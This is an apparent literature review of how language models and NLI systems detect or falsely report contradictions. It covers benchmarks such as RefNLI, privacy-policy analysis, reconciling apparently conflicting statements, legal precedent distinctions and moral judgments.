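Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, built a test called RefNLI from pairs that are likely to cause false alarms. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, searched Wikipedia for related passages, and ran an older NLI model on each claim paired with sentences from those passages. They then sampled pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong Wikipedia page but the model had still labeled it as supporting or contradicting the claim. They labeled 1,143 of these pairs by hand, 905 as neutral, 66 as contradictions and 37 as entailments.

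They gave the other 135 pairs a fourth label, "ambiguous", for cases where the answer depends on whether the two texts concern the same thing, and the texts don't make that clear. For example, a claim says Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and a sentence says "he" made his in 2009. The sentence contradicts the claim only if "he" is Khan. Ordinary NLI has no label for this, although "ambiguous" is often the right response to a charge of inconsistency, because the accuser can then see what to find out.

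Chen and colleagues trained T5-large, a small and older Google model, on various combinations of five NLI datasets. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of late 2023, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall. The counts total 1,008 pairs, so the researchers seem to have left the 135 ambiguous pairs out of the scoring.

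| Model | Contradictions caught (of 66) | False alarms (of 942) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained on SNLI only | 62 | 676 | 8% | 33% |
| T5-large, trained on all five datasets | 61 | 326 | 16% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 39 | 67 | 37% | 91% |
| Never answering "contradiction" | 0 | 0 | none | 93% |

Accuracy here measures only whether the model correctly labeled a pair as a contradiction or not. The model trained only on SNLI, a large collection of pairs based on photo captions, had the highest recall, but it called nearly three quarters of the pairs contradictions. Gemini raised far fewer false alarms but missed 27 of the 66 contradictions, and its accuracy was slightly below that of a model that never reports a contradiction. Gemini's MCC was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for the T5 model trained on all five datasets.

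These false-alarm rates are higher than the same models would have on ordinary search results, because another NLI model had already labeled every pair as support or contradiction. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is also very old now, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

A newer but much smaller model made the same kind of error on statements that differ only in a crucial detail. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases. Each case had a contradictory or puzzling statement, three rewordings of it and one coherent control. For example, one statement describes an object that is both completely red and not red at the same time and in the same respect. Its control, a standard example of an apparent conflict, says that an object is red on one side and not red on the other.

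Gemma flagged a problem in 92.6 percent of the incoherent and puzzling statements, but it accepted only 7 of the 17 controls (41.2 percent) as coherent. It labeled 8 of the controls paradoxes. It correctly classified 82.4 percent of all statements as coherent or not, barely above the 80 percent it would have scored by rejecting every statement. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the rates for the two groups, was only 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

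With so few controls, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 64 percent. Some of the controls are also doubtful, such as "The previous sentence is false", which is hard to call coherent when there is no previous sentence. Still, even at 64 percent, Gemma would be rejecting more than a third of coherent statements of this kind.

### Contradictions that models overlook

Other tests show the opposite problem, in which models miss real inconsistencies. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) described fictional maps using distances and directions between places, chosen so that they could not all be true. They asked each model either to work out where two places lie relative to each other or to point out that the information was inconsistent.

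The best results came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini detected the inconsistency in 99 percent of 380 samples and o1-mini in 91 percent, while GPT-4o, which answers more directly, detected it in 15 percent. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, detected it in only 58 percent. All 380 samples were contradictory, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100 percent, and the test doesn't measure how often o4-mini would raise a false alarm.

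The low scores may be due more to weak arithmetic than to trouble recognizing contradictions, since a model has to add up the steps between places correctly to notice that the relations are inconsistent. When Lin and colleagues gave the models consistent relations in the same format, GPT-4o's error rate was above 70 percent, DeepSeek-R1's was about 26 percent and o4-mini's was at most 3 percent.

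In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a task with no arithmetic. The task uses chains of rules such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2". In the contradiction part of the test, the prompt gives a chain of five rules and some irrelevant ones, says that X0 is true and X2 is false, and asks whether X5 is true. Since X0 leads to X2, the premises contradict each other, and Islam and colleagues count only "Indeterminate" as correct.

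The seven models that respond directly gave that answer once in 840 trials. The nine reasoning models gave it in 7.5 to 72.5 percent of trials. Most of the 16 models could follow a consistent chain of 128 rules without a mistake, so length was not the difficulty.

The seven models may still be able to recognize a contradiction. Their instructions were to use only the rules provided and to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", but, as Islam and colleagues point out, the prompt doesn't specify "Indeterminate" as the answer when the premises conflict. A model could notice the conflict and still answer "True" because the chain leads to that answer. That conclusion is valid in classical logic, where contradictory premises entail everything.

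The consistent chains are a rough check on false alarms. Most models nearly always gave the right answer to these, which was always "True", so the reasoning models were not answering "Indeterminate" at random. But only the contradictory prompts contain a sentence saying that something is false, so a model could score perfectly by answering "Indeterminate" whenever a prompt contains one. Adding a false but irrelevant item to some of the consistent prompts would rule out this shortcut.

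Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how easily fixing missed contradictions can produce false alarms. They tested 18 small models on simple relations, and 12 caught fewer than 1 percent of the contradictions. One model, Llama 3.2 1B, answered "entailment" every time and still scored about 70 percent, because about that share of the items were entailments.

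They then used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it writes. When they steered Llama only on the contradictions, it got all of them right. When they also steered it on entailments, its accuracy on those fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent. Steering had made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" but no better at recognizing one, which measuring only misses would not have revealed.

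Some of the items that this test labels contradictions only look contradictory. In one, the premises are that Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, and the test labels "Alice is next to Charlie" a contradiction. But if the three of them share a small round table, each is next to the other two. Items of this type make up 2,088 of the 4,957 contradictions in the set that Yuan and Vlachos analyze most closely. Llama wrongly answers that the premises entail the conclusion, but a model that correctly answered that they neither entail nor contradict it would also be marked wrong.

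### Measuring both errors on conflicting sources

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures for both misses and false alarms. It tested whether Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash could tell when at least one document supported a claim and another contradicted it, using 2,293 claims that each came with several documents. Gemini judged each document separately. It recognized 90.1 percent of the 1,280 conflicts and 97.7 percent of the 1,013 cases without one.

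If Gemini had the same rates on the newspaper's 1,000 pairs, about 68 percent of its reports would be correct, compared with 32 percent. But 13 of its 23 false alarms came from a set of 79 claims about contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Its false-alarm rate was 16 percent on that set and about 1 percent on the rest, where the documents mostly disagreed about plain facts. At its rates for contentious questions, only about 23 percent of its reports on the newspaper's pairs would be correct. The set of contentious claims is small, but disputes about values and policy are much more like those claims than like a disagreement over the year a university was founded.

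Liu and colleagues also define conflict more broadly than inconsistency. Some of their examples involve different things with the same name, or population figures for the same town from different dates. Counting these as conflicts makes sense for their purpose, because an answer that ignores such differences may well mislead its reader. But both documents can be true, and someone who believed both would not be inconsistent. Gemini's recall therefore partly measures how well it detects *apparent* conflicts.

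Faulty labels are also a problem. Liu and colleagues checked 50 errors by hand, about a third of the total, and traced 28 to faulty labels, some of which had been correct when the annotators wrote them but had since become outdated. Only 6 were simple inference mistakes. Another 11 involved documents that seem to contradict themselves, such as an article containing both the claim that cats may be able to read human emotions and the conclusion that there is no evidence they can.

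### "Sell" and "share" in privacy policies

Privacy policies often contain statements that look contradictory because they make broad promises and then list exceptions, often many paragraphs later. PolicyLint, a tool from 2019, looks for contradictions by reducing each sentence to a statement of who does or does not collect which data. *PoliGraph* (2022), which introduces a rival tool, examined 86 contradictions that PolicyLint had reported and found that 79 were false alarms, a precision of 8 percent.

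PolicyLint treats "share" and "sell" as the same action, so it reports a contradiction when a company says that it shares personal data with third parties but doesn't sell it, even though the company may only be passing addresses to a delivery firm. Other false alarms came from pairing promises about children with statements about users in general, or promises about advertising with statements about running the service. The PoliGraph tool requires the action, the purpose and the people concerned to match, which cut 1,566 candidate pairs to 211. A difference in the action was at least part of the reason for ruling out 624 pairs. A manual check found that only 53 of those 211 were real contradictions. Many of the others depended on conditions that the tool didn't represent, such as not collecting data when someone visits the site but collecting it when they sign up.

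A company can share data without selling it, but it can't sell data to an advertiser without sharing it. So "we do not share your data" contradicts "we sell your data to advertisers". *PoliGraph* counts two statements as conflicting only if they name the same action, and by that rule this pair would be compatible. A rule this broad removes false alarms but is likely to miss some real contradictions.

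Whether sharing data counts as selling it can also depend on the law. Brackin cites a 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in which California's attorney general determined that sharing data with advertising partners was a "sale" under the state's privacy law. If a company uses "sell" in that legal sense, its promise not to sell data conflicts with sharing data with advertising partners. If it means only handing over data for money, the promise and the sharing may be compatible. The judgment therefore depends on a definition that the policy may not state.

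Language models find contradictions that older tools overlook, but most of the contradictions the models report are false. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* compared both on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint reported five contradictions, all false, and PoliGraph rejected all five. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a precision of 9.1 percent with a simple prompt and 26.3 percent with a prompt that defined "contradiction". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 17.1 and 25.0 percent, respectively.

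Nobody can calculate recall exactly, because there was no full list of the contradictions in the ten policies. But the models found 18 real ones between them, which puts an upper limit on recall. Only 3 of the 18 turned up in more than one of the four combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.2 found 4 with the simple prompt and 5 with the detailed one, so its recall was at most 28 percent with either prompt, and it raised false alarms as well.

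Even the count of 18 may be too high. One of the contradictions is in TikTok's policy, which says the company does not share personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising" but does share information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Behavioral advertising is only one kind of advertising, so the company could be sharing data for other kinds. The two statements are compatible as they stand, though a reader has good reason to ask TikTok what it means.

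Brackin would probably call this a *pragmatic contradiction*, in which a company makes a promise and, elsewhere in the same policy, describes a practice that a reasonable consumer would not expect after reading the promise. Both statements may be true. Brackin's main example is a company that promises not to sell personal information but discloses identifiers to advertising partners. The complaint in such a case is that the company misled people, which can be serious, not that it contradicted itself. A detector that flags the pair as misleading is correct, but one that flags it as a contradiction raises a false alarm, unless disclosure counts as selling. Researchers have to decide which one they are testing for before they can count errors.

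The distinction is hard to draw even with examples. Another of Brackin's examples of a pragmatic contradiction is a company that says it shares data only when the law requires it and also says it shares data with advertising partners. Unless a law requires the company to share data with those partners, the two statements are an ordinary contradiction.

People and models also seem to disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In a pilot for Brackin's study, one reviewer judged 45 of 71 pairs flagged by an NLI model to be genuine contradictions, but a panel of three language models dismissed 57 of the 71. The panel confirmed 126 contradictions in all, 112 of which the NLI model had not flagged. By the panel's judgments, then, most of the NLI model's flags were false alarms, and it missed most of the real contradictions. But if the reviewer was right, the panel missed most of the contradictions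 among the 71 flagged pairs.

### Possible causes, and which ones researchers tested

One suspected cause of false alarms is that models react to words like "not" and to pairs of opposites. People who write contradictions for a training set often just negate the premise, so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Brackin's results fit this explanation. The NLI model in that study gave a near-certain contradiction score to two statements in the policy of Roblox, a gaming platform, one that the company doesn't share video data and the other that it shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. All three models on the panel rejected the pair because the statements concern different data. The panel unanimously rejected 562 pairs that the NLI model had scored above 0.95 out of 1.

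But Brackin didn't test whether negation was responsible. One could test this directly by rewriting the promise without a negative, for example as "only we have access to video data", and checking whether the score falls. Negation also can't be the full explanation for language models, since seven of the models that Islam and colleagues tested almost never reacted to a plain statement that X2 is false.

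A second explanation is that annotators labeled the training data as if both texts in a pair described the same thing. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the second describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators called the pair a contradiction, which makes sense only if both sentences describe the same road at the same time. A model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn to treat every pair this way.

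Chen and colleagues tested this explanation. They removed training pairs labeled as entailment or contradiction if the two texts had few words in common, reasoning that annotators had probably relied on the assumption to label them. They then retrained T5-large. Its precision on contradictions rose from 15.8 to 20.3 percent, and the share of neutral pairs it recognized correctly rose from 54 to 69 percent. But its recall fell from 92 to 85 percent.

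The assumption probably does contribute to false alarms, but this experiment doesn't show that it contributes much. Chen and colleagues also report AUROC, which measures how often the model gives a randomly chosen contradiction a higher score than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. AUROC doesn't depend on how high a score must be before the model answers "contradiction", and it rose only from 90.9 to 91.2 percent. So the new training mostly made the model less likely to report contradictions and hardly improved its ability to distinguish them from other pairs. Chen and colleagues had also changed the proportion of neutral pairs in the training data, which could by itself have made the model less likely to report contradictions.

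Prompts may also presuppose a problem. A model asked to find the contradictions in a document may report some even if there are none. Lee's prompt offered Gemma four labels, three of which described something odd about the statement. By contrast, Islam and colleagues' prompt told the model to reason from the rules and never suggested that the rules might be faulty. This difference may help explain why Gemma rejected too much and many of Islam and colleagues' models rejected too little, although the models and tasks also differ in many other ways.

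The comparison of privacy tools comes closest to a test. Defining "contradiction" in the prompt cut GPT-5.2's reports from 44 to 19 without reducing the number of correct ones, so many of its false alarms came from the lack of a definition. For example, only the prompt without a definition led to a report that WhatsApp's policy contradicts itself by naming an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one for inquiries. But both prompts asked for contradictions, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a prompt doesn't presuppose that there are any. To find out, researchers could show a model the same apparent conflicts under two instructions, "find the contradiction" and "say whether one person could hold both views", and count the false alarms under each. They would need to keep accusations out of both prompts, since a user who insists that somebody is being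 inconsistent adds pressure to agree.

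## Asking the model for the distinction that reconciles

A model can correctly call two positions compatible without being able to explain why, because it has only two answers to choose from and may favor one by default. *Judge AI* (2026), a study of models deciding appeals, suggests that models have such a default. The newer models almost always upheld the decision under appeal when earlier rulings supported upholding it, but they were less reliable when earlier rulings supported reversing it. Most real appeals fail, so a model that upholds decisions by default will usually seem to be following the earlier rulings. Asking the model for the distinction that reconciles the two positions is a stronger test, because the distinction is much harder to guess.

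Chan and colleagues test this with a task they call *reconciliatory explanation generation*. The model reads two statements that seem to contradict each other and writes one sentence that explains how both can be true.

### Two conditions for success

A second model acts as judge, using the ordinary NLI labels. Call the first statement $p$, the second $h$ and the explanation $e$, and let $J(x, y)$ be the label the judge gives to $y$ after reading $x$. The test uses only pairs for which $J(p, h)$ is "contradiction". An explanation succeeds if it meets two conditions:

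$$J(p + e,\ h) = \text{entailment} \quad \text{(effective)}$$

$$J(p,\ e) \neq \text{contradiction} \quad \text{(coherent)}$$

In the coffee example, $p$ is that Cassie hates coffee, $h$ is that she buys it every day, and $e$ is that her daily chore is to buy coffee for her coworkers. Anyone who reads $p$ and $e$ will infer $h$, so the explanation is effective. It is also coherent, because someone who hates coffee may still have to buy it for others.

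Each condition rules out a trivial explanation. A model could repeat $h$ as its explanation, but this is incoherent because the judge has already labeled $h$ as contradicting $p$. A model could also write something harmless, such as "Cassie works in an office", but that doesn't lead anyone to infer $h$.

The first condition requires more than compatibility, however. "Cassie often runs errands for her coworkers" shows how someone who hates coffee might buy it every day, but doesn't make it likely that she does. The judge's label would probably be "neutral", and the explanation would fail. Chan and colleagues chose the stricter condition because the philosopher Carl Hempel held that a good explanation makes what it explains highly likely. That makes sense for explaining facts, but it is too strict for defending someone's positions. Distinguishing fraud from free debate lets a person support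 both free speech and a ban on false drug advertisements, but it doesn't make people who support the ban likely to support free speech.

### What the models achieved

In ChaosNLI, 100 people labeled each pair of statements. Chan and colleagues took the 275 pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label. On average, 62 of the 100 people chose it, and no pair was unanimous, so some readers had presumably thought of a way for both statements to be true. In one pair, a speaker says that a man donates a lot of the material but not everything, and the second statement is that he donates all of it. Both can be true if he gives all he has but the speaker needs more.

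The judge, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, labeled 195 of the 275 pairs as contradictions, and only those count toward the scores. Thirteen models wrote explanations: five Qwen 3.5 models from Alibaba, five Gemma 4 models and three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI. Each ran in two modes, answering directly or thinking first. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Coherent (thinking) | Effective (thinking) | Successful (thinking) | Successful (direct) |
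|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0 | 79.5 | 62.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.2 | 70.3 | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.5 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 85.1 | 38.5 | 31.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 72.8 | 22.1 | 16.4 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, with 122 of the 195 pairs (62.56 percent). Luna succeeded on 121 and Terra, the third GPT-5.6 model, on 119, so the three are effectively tied.

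Most models gave coherent answers more often than effective ones, which is unsurprising, since even an irrelevant sentence is usually coherent. Sol is an exception. Its published rates imply that 34 of its 73 failures were coherent but ineffective, 33 were effective but contradicted the first statement, and 6 were neither coherent nor effective. The 33 are more worrying because they allow for the second statement by denying the first, so someone who defended their own positions this way would be giving one of them up.

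### Longer reasoning and failure

In thinking mode, each of the 13 models wrote more on average when its explanation failed than when it succeeded. This might be because some pairs are harder, so Chan and colleagues fitted a regression that accounts for which model wrote the explanation and how many of the 100 people had called the pair a contradiction. Doubling the output length was still associated with 44 percent lower odds of success, equivalent to a chance of about 36 percent instead of 50 percent.

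This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes failure. Students also spend longest on the exam questions they find hardest and often get those wrong, but hurrying wouldn't help them. The regression only partly controls for difficulty, because the number of people who saw a contradiction is a rough measure of how hard a pair is for a particular model. A pair can look contradictory to most readers and still be easy to reconcile, or the reverse.

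Other results in the same study, however, suggest that thinking helps. All 13 models succeeded more often when they thought first than when they answered directly, and Luna's success rate rose from 35 to 62 percent on the same pairs. Chan and colleagues also describe two cases of "overthinking", in which Qwen models thought of a promising explanation after 6 or 7 percent of their output and then kept redrafting. Both final explanations passed, so the extra thinking was wasteful but not harmful. To test whether longer thinking itself lowers the success rate, researchers could give a model the same pairs many times with random limits on how long it may think.

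### How reliable the judge is

Two of the researchers labeled 104 of the explanations themselves. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Kappa was 0.43 between the two researchers, and 0.39 and 0.37 between the judge and each of them. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately well, and the judge agreed with each of them nearly as well.

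The two people agreed on 79 of the explanations, and the judge matched them on 65 of those, or 82 percent. The published precision and recall imply that both people accepted 17 of the 79 and the judge accepted 21, with only 12 in common. A judge that rejected every explanation would therefore have matched them on 62, or 78 percent, only slightly fewer than the actual judge. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, since the people had to decide whether an explanation was plausible and the judge only had to look for a contradiction.

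This could bias the scores in either direction. The judge passed 9 explanations that both people rejected, but it rejected 5 that both accepted. For a model like Sol, which writes many good explanations, the wrongful rejections could outnumber the wrongful passes, in which case its true success rate would be higher than 62.56 percent.

The judge rejects most irrelevant explanations. Chan and colleagues tested it with decoys that reused words from the two statements without reconciling them, and it passed about 2 percent of the model-written decoys and 6 percent of the human-written ones. When they replaced the judge with GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rates changed little. Neither check covers explanations that are relevant but far-fetched.

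### A good distinction and an ad hoc one

An explanation that flips the judge's label, like the stories about the friend who avoids French restaurants, shows only that the two statements could both be true. Scoring by hand also shows that some of the explanations that passed are poor distinctions.

In one pair, the first statement is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints (advertising inserts printed in advance), and the second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was that the low price is for a single copy and that a bundle of about 100 could cost $5, and the judge accepted this. But a simpler distinction is that one figure is the bottom of the price range and the other is the top. A single sheet might cost 5 cents and a thick catalog $5.

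| Check | Range of prices | Bundle of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the first statement | Yes | Yes |
| Makes the second statement likely | Yes | Yes |
| Has some basis in the wording | Yes, "as low as" and "as much as" | No, neither statement mentions bundles |
| Fails when the conflict is real | Yes | No |

The last check is to change the first statement to "no preprint costs more than 6 cents". This now conflicts with a price of $5, and the range of prices can't resolve the conflict because it stops at 6 cents. The bundle still "reconciles" the two statements, as it would almost any two prices. That makes it ad hoc by the earlier standard, because nobody would accept it in other disputes about what something costs.

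### The missing control

Chan and colleagues told every model to reconcile every pair. Their prompt refers to an "apparent contradiction" and gives the model no way to answer that the two statements really do conflict. So Sol's score doesn't show whether it would also make up a reconciliation for statements that genuinely conflict.

The same gap affects their training experiment. They trained Qwen 3.5 2B by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favor the ones that score higher. An effective explanation earned 1 point if the first statement entailed it and half a point if it was only compatible with that statement. An explanation lost a point if it contradicted the first statement or left the second in contradiction. So a model that wrote "these can't both be true" would probably have lost a point every time, even when it was right.

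Training somewhat improved the model's accuracy at solving mysteries without thinking first. On 250 murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 38.4 percent to between 40.5 and 43.5 percent, depending on a training setting. On 191 detective puzzles, it rose from 22.5 percent to at most 24.6 percent, a gain of about four puzzles. The untrained model scored higher than this when it thought first, with 57.2 percent on the murder mysteries and 25.7 percent on the detective puzzles. Practice at making awkward facts fit together could plausibly help with mysteries, but Chan and colleagues did not compare the trained model with one trained on another task. They also report no test of whether the training made the model more willing to explain away genuine conflicts, which seems a risk given how they scored it.

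A proper control would mix real conflicts with apparent ones, tell the model that some pairs can't be reconciled, and accept "no distinction works" as an answer. The earlier advertising item would be suitable, because a good answer to the plain version gives the distinction, while the right answer to the "including" version is that nothing reconciles the two statements. The instructions have to fix the background assumptions and forbid the model to change them, because otherwise it could reconcile almost any pair by inventing enough facts.

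Researchers would then report both the share of apparent conflicts for which the model gives a sound distinction and the share of genuine conflicts for which it offers a distinction anyway. Suppose one model scores 90 and 85 percent and another 65 and 5 percent. The first would score higher on a test like the existing one, even though it barely distinguishes apparent conflicts from genuine ones. The genuine conflicts would also test the judge, since it would be wrong to accept any distinction offered for them.

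### Distinguishing a precedent

Lawyers look for reconciling distinctions as part of their work. In common-law countries such as the United States, courts generally follow earlier rulings, called *precedents*, in cases with similar facts. A lawyer who wants a different result can *distinguish* the precedent by showing that a relevant fact differs, which lets the court decide the new case the other way without contradicting the earlier ruling.

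*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the differences that matter between legal cases. The researchers reduced each trade-secret dispute to four facts, each favoring one side. A difference between a precedent and the current case counts as a distinction if it weakens the comparison, either because the side that won the precedent has lost an advantage it had there or because the side that lost has gained a new one.

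Not every distinction justifies a different outcome. Suppose a company won the earlier case partly because it had guarded its secret with security measures, and the company in the new case had none. The second company can *downplay* the difference if it made outsiders promise not to disclose the secret, because that also shows an effort to protect it. If it did nothing else to protect the secret, its opponent can *emphasize* the difference. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction *significant* if one side can emphasize it and the other can't downplay it. A program worked out the right answers from fixed rules and a diagram that links each fact to broader legal issues.

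There were three tasks with 253 items each, and five models that think before answering:

- List the distinctions between two cases. Every model got 100 percent.
- Decide whether one given distinction can be emphasized and whether it can be downplayed. Scores ran from 64.82 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92.09 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.
- List all the significant distinctions. Scores ran from 11.46 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33.99 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.

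So models easily found differences but had trouble working out which of them mattered. Scores on the last task were low partly because a model got credit only if its whole list was correct. Qwen3 judged 79 percent of distinctions correctly on the second task. At that rate, a model with four distinctions to judge, as in an example that Zhang and colleagues print, will get all four right only 38 percent of the time, which is close to Qwen3's actual score. But the same calculation predicts about 72 percent for GPT-5, which scored below Qwen3, so GPT-5 must have had further trouble putting the steps together.

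The test measures how well a model keeps track of the links in a diagram, as well as its legal judgment. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b, for instance, wrongly called a distinction significant because it overlooked one link. The results also resemble those for reconciling statements. Qwen3 scored 79 percent on the second task with thinking and 30 percent without it, but GPT-5 wrote 45 percent more text on the items it got wrong than on those it got right. Here too, harder items could explain the longer reasoning.

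When no relevant fact differs, a court that wants the opposite result has to *overrule* the precedent, which means rejecting it. Distinguished precedents therefore correspond roughly to apparent conflicts, and overruled ones to genuine conflicts. A test could include both kinds and use the courts' decisions as its answers, but these would need checking, because a court can claim to distinguish a precedent that it is really abandoning. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) covers only overruled precedents. The courts in its cases state openly that they are overruling an earlier case, but models still relied on shortcuts, such as the rule that an earlier case can't overrule a later one, and did worse on older cases.

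### Knowing when to stop

The nearest thing to a control for over-reconciling also comes from trade secret law. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 30 sets of cases, each with a current case and two precedents that shared no relevant facts with it. The prompt asked the models to argue from the precedents, but to write a set phrase and stop if there were no shared facts. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of the 30 sets. No other model stopped in more than 17, and three never did. One model's reasoning repeated the instruction to stop if nothing matched, but the model then claimed that two facts were present in both cases.

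Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, ran a similar test with 90 sets, shorter cases and different prompts. This time GPT-4o never stopped, so whether a model reports that there is no argument can evidently depend a great deal on the setup. They then added a separate checker, another copy of the model instructed to look for a factual basis and order a stop if it found none. The share of sets in which the system stopped rose to 13 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

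When the cases did share relevant facts, the finished arguments used between 89 and 97 percent of the facts available. A stopped argument would have used none, so the checker was not simply stopping everything. A test of reconciling needs evidence like this, which covers both errors.

These models are now old, and comparing two lists of facts is much easier than recognizing that two positions conflict. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a newer study on a related problem, looked at what models do when the ruling a court relied on isn't among the options. Neither language models nor decision models, which give a probability for each option, were reliable alone. Pairing the two halved the strongest language model's wrong citations.

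### Pairs of moral verdicts

People often call two moral verdicts inconsistent, such as condemning someone who traps stray cats but approving of someone who traps rats. The charge is unfair if the cases differ in a way that matters morally. No published test seems to ask models to name that difference, but some studies check whether models' verdicts respond to it.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 short descriptions of behavior, changing a few words, or even one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. They had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models. The table shows the average ratings before and after the change for four of the descriptions.

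| Change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully, then rightfully, convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across, then into, a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

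Across all 30 descriptions, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Ratings from Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. All four models are old or fairly small, so newer ones may well do better. Some of the people probably missed the changed word too, since their average rating for helping a man into a busy intersection was still well above zero.

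This design catches only one kind of error. A model that changed its verdict after every rewording, relevant or not, would look very sensitive, so the test also needs changes that shouldn't affect the verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes 10 scenarios in two equivalent wordings and another 10 that vary details such as nationality, age or criminal history. Someone still has to decide which details are irrelevant, and a criminal record is sometimes relevant.

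Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between a model's answers. They asked three small models to answer three questions about each scenario from the standpoint of a single ethical theory, then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. In the worst case, 78 percent of the pairs were contradictory. But the questions varied "to reflect slightly different moral tensions", so there might sometimes have been a good reason for the answers to differ, and the researchers didn't ask the models for one.

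Asking the model for the distinction would make a better test, especially with a follow-up question based on its answer. Suppose a model condemns the cat traps, accepts the rat traps, and explains that rats spread disease. The next question could describe stray cats that carry a dangerous disease and rats that don't. If the model's verdicts depend on disease, it should now be more willing to accept the cat traps and less willing to accept the rat traps. If its verdicts stay the same, they probably never depended on disease.

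## Testing on real arguments and charges of hypocrisy

Most of the tests so far use statements that researchers picked or wrote for comparison. In a real dispute, a model first has to find the two positions in a long exchange, work out who holds them, and notice that somebody is alleging an inconsistency. Researchers in *argument mining*, the automatic extraction of claims and the relations between them from text, have labeled many thousands of real arguments. Their labels help with parts of this work but don't establish whether a charge of inconsistency is sound.

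### Attack is not the same as conflict

Argument mining programs mainly look for two relations. One claim *supports* another if it gives a reason to accept it, and *attacks* another if it gives a reason to doubt or reject it. A *rebuttal* attacks a conclusion. An *undercut* attacks the inference from a premise to a conclusion, so the premise and the conclusion may both still be true.

Suppose Maya says, "The city should close Mill Street to cars, because the shops on Bank Street did better after it closed." Ben could attack this in either way:

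- Rebuttal: "The city should keep Mill Street open, because ambulances use it."
- Undercut: "Bank Street is full of tourists, and Mill Street isn't."

The undercut is compatible with everything Maya said. She could accept it and still want the street closed because it would be quieter, and Ben might also want it closed but think her argument is poor. The rebuttal contradicts her conclusion, so no one could consistently hold both. But Maya holds one and Ben holds the other, so they disagree without either being inconsistent. An annotator would label both replies as attacks.

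A speaker can also be inconsistent without anyone attacking them for it. If Ben argued last month for closing another street that ambulances use just as much, he needs to explain the difference. But an annotator who labels one conversation at a time would never compare the two remarks.

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) treats attacks between arguments by the same author as a sign of program error. With plain prompting, 17.75 percent of the attacks a model found were between arguments by the same author. A method that also used the model's internal probabilities reduced this to 7.17 percent. Treating such attacks as likely errors makes sense for mapping a debate, since people rarely argue against themselves. But a program tuned this way would discard the pairs that matter most to someone looking for inconsistency.

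### What argument mining benchmarks measure

Until a few years ago, the best programs were small language models trained for one labeling task. According to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), well-prompted LLMs can now beat them at labeling relations, and LLMs with extra training on the task do best on the standard collections.

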